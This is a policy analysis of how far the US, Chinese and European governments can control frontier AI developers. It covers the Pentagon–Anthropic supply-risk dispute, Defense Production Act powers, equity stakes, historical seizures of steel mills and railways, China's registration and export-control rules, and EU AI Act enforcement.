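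Anthropic denies that it wanted a say in operations. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, said under oath that the company had offered contract wording to rule this out, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The company also argues that a supplier gives a buyer valuable information when it warns against relying on its product for a certain use. If the government responds by calling the supplier a threat to national security, the argument goes, other suppliers will learn to keep such doubts to themselves.

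Declining to buy Claude would not have fully addressed the Pentagon's concern, because a contractor might still have built the model into a weapon or a planning tool. The department therefore had a reasonable case for excluding Claude from contract work as well as from its own computers. There was no comparable case for banning a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic, or for the president's order to civilian agencies, since a veterans' hospital that drafts letters with Claude does not endanger a military operation.

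This difference in reach also helps to explain why two courts disagreed about the motive for the same events. Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic unless it accepted a contract clause, so its refusal to sign is the most likely reason for removing Claude from military work. But Michael's memorandum also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. The wider bans did nothing to make military systems more reliable, and a wish to punish Anthropic explains them better.

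### The customer left, but the terms stayed

The Pentagon quickly excluded Anthropic. It cancelled its contracts, ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in military work. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military buys AI in wartime. Anthropic's victory in California freed the civilian agencies from the president's ban, but the § 4713 order remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advised defence contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement.

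The government could exclude Anthropic over its objection but could not make it accept the clause the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations that began in autumn 2025, when the department was bargaining as an important customer. There is no public sign that the company gave up either of the remaining two after Hegseth's ultimatum. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a compromise on the wording may have been close, but the two sides did not sign one. These events don't prove that ordinary bargaining works better than threats, because Anthropic probably began by giving up the restrictions that mattered least to it.

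Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. If a developer had revenue of $400 million a year, a contract paying $100 million a year would provide a quarter of it, and a designation that drove away other customers could ruin the company. Such a company might well accept the Pentagon's terms before anyone threatened it, and the public would never learn which limits it had wanted to keep.

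## Could a government take over a developer?

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February 2026, he also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week. No US president is known to have used the act to compel a frontier developer, or to have tried to take one over. Statutes, court cases and earlier seizures still roughly indicate how far a president could get.

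### Orders a firm must accept

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president move the government's orders to the front of a firm's queue, but the developer still decides what model it sells. If Claude's servers were full, the Pentagon's requests would run immediately, ahead of a bank's. This power is well established. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that officials regularly use it to buy goods and software.

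Title I also lets the president require a capable firm to accept a contract, and gives the president power to allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. An allocation order today might reserve some of Amazon's chips for a military project. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting the defence need in any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government has hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, except for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

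Lawyers disagree about whether these powers could force a firm to train or alter a model. If Hegseth had demanded the existing Claude without Anthropic's usage policy, the government could have argued that it wanted the same weights on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation clause slightly favours the government, because it lets the president set whatever conditions he considers necessary.

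An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Some agencies also hold that the act can oblige a firm to supply things it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal court that hears military appeals, replies that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and it did not. A Commerce Department regulation lets firms reject orders for items they don't supply unless the department directs otherwise, so it would not protect a developer from a determined administration. A developer could also claim that its training choices are a form of speech, but courts haven't settled that question.

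The president could therefore probably get an existing model on new terms, but probably not a retrained one. Even an order that survived in court would bind only the company. The act's criminal penalty is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and a prosecutor would struggle to tell a deliberately poor training run from an honest failure.

Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A House bill would renew the act for five years but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0, seven weeks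 after Hegseth's threat. The new condition would restrain a president only slightly, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

### Shares and conditions

In August 2025 the US government converted grants it had awarded to the chipmaker Intel into shares. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government put in $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company and received no board seat. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The shares give the government a claim on Intel's future value but very little formal say over what Intel makes.

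Officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about similar stakes in 2026. Dolan wrote in a June Reuters column, *Automatic for the people?*, that they discussed having the firms cede shares voluntarily. OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% stake, while a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had held no such talks. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, 5% would be worth $70 billion. That stake would not by itself let the government choose any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them.

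Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer. His bill, described in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund with votes and board seats. The votes and seats matter more than the percentage because, unless the law also rewrote Anthropic's voting rules, a government that held half of the company's ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the votes. The founders' special share would dilute its vote, and the trust would still elect most of the directors.

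Anthropic prefers to share its wealth without giving officials a vote. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund inside the company, if stockholders agree, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

A government can also attach conditions to something a developer wants from it. It could lease federal land for a data centre on condition that the operator admits inspectors or reserves a tenth of the chips for public research. This would give it rights over the machines without having to run them. Panellists on a technology podcast discussed by Daily Maverick, who are usually fierce critics of government intervention, suggested making a public stake of 5–10% a condition of operating on American soil.

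The courts would limit such a demand. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an authority may demand money for a land-use permit only if the demand is connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportionate to it. A demand for a tenth of OpenAI's shares would have little connection to a data centre's noise or water use. The government has more freedom to set conditions when it offers its own land or money than when a company asks to build on land the company already owns.

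### A joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He argued that start-ups cannot protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that decisions about a technology of such military importance should be made by an elected government and its chain of command. He thought developers and cloud companies might join more or less voluntarily, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, without outright nationalisation. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

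*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some ways a government could attract participants to such a project: money, better security, extra computing power, good data, less bureaucracy and appeals to patriotism. The government could also make staying out impractical. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a project that monopolised the necessary chips would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else, without the government taking ownership of any developer.

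In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke consider comparisons with the Manhattan Project unrealistic because the AI industry has over a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They expect the US government to gradually add controls as its security concerns grow, and to fully nationalise developers only as a last resort. Officials mostly want to keep the technology from China and decide how the military uses it, and can pursue both without owning a laboratory.

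So far, the events of 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, although his dates have not passed. The government restricted a model, excluded a supplier and obtained early access to other models, but did not start a joint project. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes as the beginning of nationalisation. That definition is too broad, because a veto like the June order doesn't let officials decide what a company builds.

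### Seizure and its price

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Their managers stayed in place but took orders from Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and five years earlier it had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

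In 1952 the Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but Truman could not rely on it because, as his lawyers admitted, he had not met its conditions. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953, and only three of the original seven titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over the plant of a firm that refuses certain military orders. But it covers "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a model. A president who wanted to take over a whole developer would need a new statute to be sure of having the legal authority.

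The steel companies waited eight weeks for the ruling and then got their mills back. The same remedy would work less well for a developer, because in eight weeks officials could copy the weights and study the company's research. A judge could order them to delete everything but could not be certain they had done so. A developer would therefore need a temporary court order within days.

Even with a statute, the government would have to pay. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which usually means its market value. The government would also have to pay if it took only the weights, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Buying OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion would cost about a third of annual federal spending. The government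 would not have to pay in advance, so the clause would not necessarily delay a seizure.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the owners should get no compensation. He says that a few untrustworthy men control a dangerous technology that is entering the security services and threatens people's jobs, and that the public should take it from them as a matter of sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act. But the act no longer gives the government a general power to requisition property, and Congress cannot exempt a seizure from the Fifth Amendment by ordinary law. A levy like Sanders's might come closer to what Ackerman wants, though the companies would argue that it was effectively a taking.

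Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for a takeover if investors lose faith in the two companies. The government could then buy them cheaply from willing sellers, but it would also take on their debts and whatever problems had put off other buyers.

### What would change hands

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that no single organisation holds the whole chain from the model to its final use. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore get only Anthropic's part.

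| What the government would need | What a court order could transfer | What it could not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The copies that the developer and its American hosts hold | Copies that thieves or foreign hosts already have |
| Chips and power | The developer's own machines and its rights under leases | Chips that nobody has made yet, or power stations that nobody has built |
| Staff | Employment contracts, code and research notes | The work of anyone who resigns |
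| Supplier contracts | Existing rights and debts, if the government takes the company's shares | Good terms on the next contract |
| The next training run | Data, plans and partly trained models | The judgement needed to finish it |

Taking the shares would be simpler than taking the assets one by one, because the company would remain the party to its contracts. Some suppliers might have the right to cancel if the owner changed. The government would also take on the company's bills, including about $450 billion that Anthropic reportedly owes under its cloud contracts. Amazon would still own the campus in Indiana, so the government would need another order to control the machines there directly, and would owe Amazon compensation too.

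American courts don't order people to work for an employer, and the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, most agreements not to join a competitor are void. Researchers often stay to receive more shares. A takeover would remove that incentive and pay them cash for the shares they already owned.

After a takeover, the government could replace researchers' financial incentive to stay. Paying 1,000 key researchers $5 million each would cost $5 billion, about half a percent of the price of a trillion-dollar company. Money would not persuade those who objected to working for the military, and a secret project might have to exclude many foreign researchers who wanted to stay. Because much of what researchers know is tacit, the government would find out how much knowledge it had lost only when it tried to train the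 next model.

### The railways in 1917

The United States has taken over a whole industry before. In 1917 its railways were carrying supplies for the First World War, and freight piled up on the way to the eastern ports. Railway presidents tried to coordinate traffic through a voluntary board, but their companies kept competing, and antitrust law discouraged them from pooling their business. President Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December. A 1916 act let the president take over transport systems in wartime, so Wilson had the statutory authority that Truman later lacked.

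William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the railway companies as one network. He cut duplicate passenger trains, pooled freight wagons, ordered standard locomotives and raised wages, while experienced railwaymen kept managing the lines. In March 1918 Congress set the payment to each company at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. By the summer traffic was moving much more freely, helped by better weather. Income did not cover the guaranteed payments, so the Treasury made up the difference. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920.

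This is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project, which the government controlled from the start, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes. Wilson took over working private companies, as a government would have to do with OpenAI or Google. The case shows that a state with a clear statute can quickly take control of a large industry and keep it running if it pays the owners and leaves the managers in place.

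The railroad comparison fails because McAdoo had to move more freight over existing tracks, using methods that thousands of people knew, while a frontier developer that only kept its existing models running would fall behind within months. The payment formula, based on average past income, would also fail. Anthropic lost money in recent years, so that average would be far below its market value, which depends on future profits.

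Railway workers also had few other employers in their industry, because Wilson took over nearly all the main lines at once. If the government took over only Anthropic, Anthropic's researchers could join OpenAI without leaving San Francisco. To prevent that, the government would have to take over every leading American developer, and even then it could not stop people from changing careers or moving abroad.

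### A single owner

The takeover most likely to keep the researchers would leave the country with one owner of frontier AI. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could refuse, and the public learned of the dispute. A government laboratory would have no separate owner who could refuse, and secrecy rules could stop its staff from speaking publicly. Governments have always needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, who can resign or disobey. Capable AI agents would let governments act with the cooperation of fewer people.

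Aschenbrenner argues that an elected government, with courts and a constitution, is a safer owner than an unelected chief executive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that centralising AI may be crucial to keeping the state's monopoly on violence if the technology becomes powerful enough to threaten it. Private control does not guarantee accountability, since Mark Zuckerberg alone can outvote Meta's other shareholders. But courts and legislatures can check a government partly because the government doesn't own everything they might need to investigate it. Ackerman's proposal has the same difficulty, because he objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state and nationalisation would make them part of it.

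In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of government takeover. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in AI companies would choose which firms and applications to favour. He thinks both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes threaten innovation and free speech, and that broad taxes or general regulation would address the real problems better. His argument is persuasive against taking over firms to share their profits, because a tax can do that. It is weaker on security, because a tax would not stop foreign spies from stealing model weights. He also treats very different degrees of control as the same danger. A small stake without a board seat, like the US government's stake in Intel, would give officials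 little power over what a developer trains.

Less drastic powers would be enough for most of the purposes officials have mentioned. Security rules can protect weights, priority orders can secure access, and taxes can give the public a share of the profits. The case for a takeover is strongest if private developers prove unable to keep their models safe from theft or under control, and the government can show it would do better. Congress could then set a date for returning the companies, as the 1918 railway law did. But the date would protect the public less than it did in 1920, because the government could return a company and keep a copy of the weights.

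## Is control divided differently in China?

In China, as in the United States, private companies build the leading AI models, and founders control most of the start-ups among them. Beijing would therefore still have something to take over, contrary to the common claim that these companies are already arms of the state. But Chinese officials can intervene at more points than American officials can, and a company that disagrees has little hope of getting a court to overrule them.

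### Who builds and owns Chinese models

Large internet companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent train models with money from shopping, advertising and games. Five start-ups compete with them. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by a company that analyses corporate records, gives their ownership in August 2026:

| Start-up | Who controls it | Stake traced to government bodies |
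|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1% |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | No figure |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Unclear since it changed its legal form in April | State investors joined in January; size unknown |

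None of the thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen traced their owners and found eighteen government bodies behind the investment funds, with indirect stakes ranging from 7.4% for the national pension fund to 0.1% for a district office. These percentages measure economic interest, not voting rights, and a pension fund that invests through another fund normally has no say in what Moonshot trains. In most cases, the figures also cover only the mainland company, because Chinese filings don't show who owns a parent company abroad.

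The government stake in DeepSeek is the smallest of those traced, but it belongs to a national AI fund that is reportedly the only outside investor with a vote. The other investors in DeepSeek's June 2026 financing round took non-voting shares. The fund can't outvote founder Liang Wenfeng, so its stake probably gives officials more access to the company than power over its decisions.

### How they earn money

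Six leading Chinese companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026). A summary by 张 (Zhang), *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives annualised revenue of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The total is $11 billion, against $105 billion for the two American companies. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to their models and exclude other AI business.

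DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported about $71 million for the first seven months of the year, an average of about $10 million a month. The research firm Rhodium Group put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $500 million in the summer, or about $42 million a month. Either sales jumped around midsummer or one of the figures is wrong.

Epoch AI divides the companies' income into five streams. One is consumer apps, which have huge audiences but few paying users. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in 2025, and the app business had a gross margin under 5%.

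Developers also sell access to their models through an API, and open release hurts that business. On 26 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling access on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later twelve other companies were offering the same model there, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use of the model grew 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

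Custom systems for companies and governments are more profitable. Z.ai built models for a Hangzhou city company to help with public transport and flood control, among other things. Such work brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a margin of nearly 49%. Z.ai then chose to shrink the business because each system took so much labour to deliver and maintain. By the first half of 2026, the business's share of revenue had fallen to 13.5%.

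Licence fees are still an experiment. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. Moonshot may struggle to enforce the requirement because it isn't clear that copyright protects model weights. The fifth stream is indirect revenue, as when Alibaba's models bring customers to its cloud or ByteDance sells advertising to the makers of AI-generated short dramas.

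This income doesn't cover the start-ups' costs. MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times their revenue, and more than half of that spending went to computing power, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. They need investors, and the state has become a large one. Foreign investors' share of Chinese venture capital deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and an American order restricting such investments sped up their departure. American policy therefore probably made Chinese start-ups more dependent on their own government.

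Most state money goes into hardware. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026 (凤凰网, *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026). For chips and servers, state investors supplied 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks the government is unlikely to fund frontier laboratories directly (TVN24, *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Tencent was backing DeepSeek's latest round, which fits Wright's view.

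### Registration, board seats and Party branches

Since August 2023 a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, when the regulator approved the first group of services. A developer can still train a model and use it internally without registering. Recorded Future, a security company, concluded in 2025 that the rules probably delay developers of public products but are unlikely to hold back frontier research.

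The state can also buy a seat on a company's board. In 2021 an investor backed by the internet regulator and other public bodies took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Chinese company law also requires firms to provide conditions for the activities of Communist Party branches. Little is publicly known about what the branches do in AI companies, or whether a state-appointed director has ever changed a decision about training or release. Party membership gives little indication of either. Of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a 2025 list that WireScreen uses, seven were Party members, and six of those were officials or laboratory directors.

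### Chips, travel and foreign buyers

The evidence that Beijing tells developers which chips to use comes mostly from unnamed sources. One example is the reported instruction in September 2025 to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors, but that the company went back to Nvidia's after training runs kept failing. If the account is accurate, officials could influence DeepSeek's choice of chips but could not solve the technical problems with Huawei's.

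Chinese chips have since improved. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on domestic processors. But in June 2026 Epoch AI examined more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese developers and found that the developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring alternatives. Companies with good reason to fear new American export rules would explore alternatives even without instruction from Beijing.

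Evidence about travel is even thinner. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That report also relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule specifies who needs permission to travel.

Control over foreign takeovers is much better documented. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Although Manus had moved to Singapore, a security review led by China's state planning agency forced the parties to reverse the deal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The decision did not ruin Manus, which raised $500 million from other investors the following October.

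### Data, intelligence and public computers

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Officials could in principle use it to demand a developer's model weights or its users' conversations. There is no confirmed public case of this, but it may have happened, since both sides would keep such a demand secret.

China has publicly enforced its data laws. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator opened an investigation and had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. The export rules that China proposed in October 2026 would extend this kind of control from data to models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal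 category, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". Both restrictions would apply even if the data never left China. A model trained on important data would not need a licence if that data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer met several other conditions.

The state also offers developers money and computing power. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. It concludes that private firms drive most of China's progress and that the state has allocated chips wastefully. A city that subsidises computing time can favour one company over another, but the largest developers get most of their chips elsewhere.

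### The October draft on open models

In July 2026, three unnamed people told Reuters that the Commerce Ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The officials also discussed restricting who may fund start-ups, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. At the time, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that the government already had the power to limit open releases but had not used it.

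On 16 October the ministry published a draft that largely bore the Reuters account out. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The licence requirement would cover the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
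- it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as overall performance, safety or volume of use.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have met the first condition, since the largest took about a fifth of the required computing power. Four models, including Kimi K3, had met the second. The third is so broad that it could apply to many more.

The draft would restrict transfers of the model itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad but not access through an API. A Chinese developer could therefore serve a closed model to foreigners without a licence but might need one to publish the weights of an equally capable open model. The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 over the internet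 as an export.

How strict the controls will be depends on rules that the ministry has not finished. It has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, which would keep it informed but give it little opportunity to refuse. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk observes that this gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final. Consultation ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

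One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they transfer or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, and before a foreign party takes control of them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that it is still unsettled which activities require registration. An account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). There is no public report of a refusal.

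Developers have nevertheless become more careful. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest flagship Qwen, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, so it probably influenced these decisions, but it can't explain all of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back that model's weights because of its hacking abilities in the summer, before the ministry published anything. Alibaba first kept its best model closed in the spring, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing theirs, and Transpacifica read that as company strategy.

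### Are the companies arms of the state?

Beijing has overruled companies. It undid the sale of Manus, kept Baidu's chatbot from the general public for months and punished Didi. If the reports about chips are right, it also pressed developers to give up better processors for worse ones. In each case the company had wanted something different from the state, as an obedient branch of government would not. The state got its way in every case except DeepSeek's training runs.

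Companies moved before the state on the biggest decisions about models. Liang paid for DeepSeek out of his hedge fund, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. Open release began as a way for companies without enough chips or foreign customers to win users. Laboratories had been publishing weights for years by July 2026, when President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai organisation that is meant to spread Chinese AI abroad, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules for how developers release open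 models. ByteDance and Alibaba, however, were keeping their top models closed when Xi spoke.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes, though, that government support contributed substantially to the success of open models but was not the only cause. "Arms of the state" is therefore a bad description of how Chinese developers choose what to train, but it better describes what happens when officials decide that a particular choice matters to national security.

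Singer and Sheehan argue that since 2017, Beijing has loosened its rules when it felt behind in technology and tightened them when it felt strong. The October draft fits this pattern because it followed a summer of Chinese successes, but fear of what hackers could do with the models may explain the draft equally well.

### Two limits on Beijing

The Chinese government could order a developer to train a larger model, but it can't supply the chips developers most want, because the United States restricts them. By June 2026 Chinese companies had about 2.6 million H100-equivalents and American ones about 20 million, according to Epoch AI figures in 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*. On a Chinese resale site, sellers were asking nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server that costs about an eighth as much in the United States. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to rented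 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Wright argues that financial limits could prove more decisive than the chip shortage in the long run, because Chinese companies' revenue covers so little of their spending. The government could ease the financial limits if it chose to, but easing the chip shortage would take years of industrial progress.

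Beijing also can't recall published weights, so a licence rule can affect only unpublished models. Kimi K3 is well above the draft's size threshold, but foreigners have been able to download it since July. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of new models later.

### The two countries compared

| Power | United States | China |
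|---|---|---|
| Build | Private developers | Private developers, with more state money behind their hardware |
| Run | Developers and cloud companies; anyone with the hardware, for open models | The same, with fewer of the best chips |
| Change | Developers; officials won new safeguards by blocking Fable 5 | Developers; officials screen public services before launch |
| Withhold | Developers of closed models | Developers of closed models; those that publish weights give it up |
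| Stop | Officials, by export order for eighteen days in June 2026 | Officials, by refusing registration or reversing a sale; export licences proposed |
| Take | Untested; probably needs a new law, and the government must pay | Untested; courts would be unlikely to prevent it |

Private companies have the ability to build frontier AI in both countries, and the two governments' legal powers over them overlap more than is usually suggested. American officials can also force a foreign buyer to give up a company, as they did when they made Grindr's Chinese owner sell the dating app. But each government has a power the other lacks: Chinese regulators approve AI services before the public can use them, and the United States can deny advanced chips to companies abroad.

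The checks on these powers differ more. China's procedures are not always worse. Its Commerce Ministry published the October list and invited comments for a month, while the American order against Anthropic was sent in a private letter and took effect the same day. The difference appears when a company objects. Anthropic criticised the Pentagon in public, sued it and persuaded a judge that officials had punished it for what it said. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the record share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. They cited changes in regulation, and no court examined whether the speech was the real reason.

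Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Party, and no AI developer is known to have challenged a national-security decision. Companies can still bargain in private, as the July meetings suggest, and officials have economic reasons not to damage an industry they want to lead the world. These restraints depend on the government's view of its interests. It is also hard to judge from outside how often Beijing overrides a developer's objection, because a developer that objected would have good reason to keep quiet.

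## What do countries without a leading developer control?

The fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States and China, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Other countries differ in what they can offer or refuse frontier developers. The European Union can close a large market to them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has land, power and capital, and the United Kingdom has expert testers. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some control over chip production, but it doesn't let them decide what a developer does with the chips it already has. Most other countries control little beyond their own use of AI.

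### The European Union's market

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report.

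The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, far more than California's law allows.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published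 summaries of their training data. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

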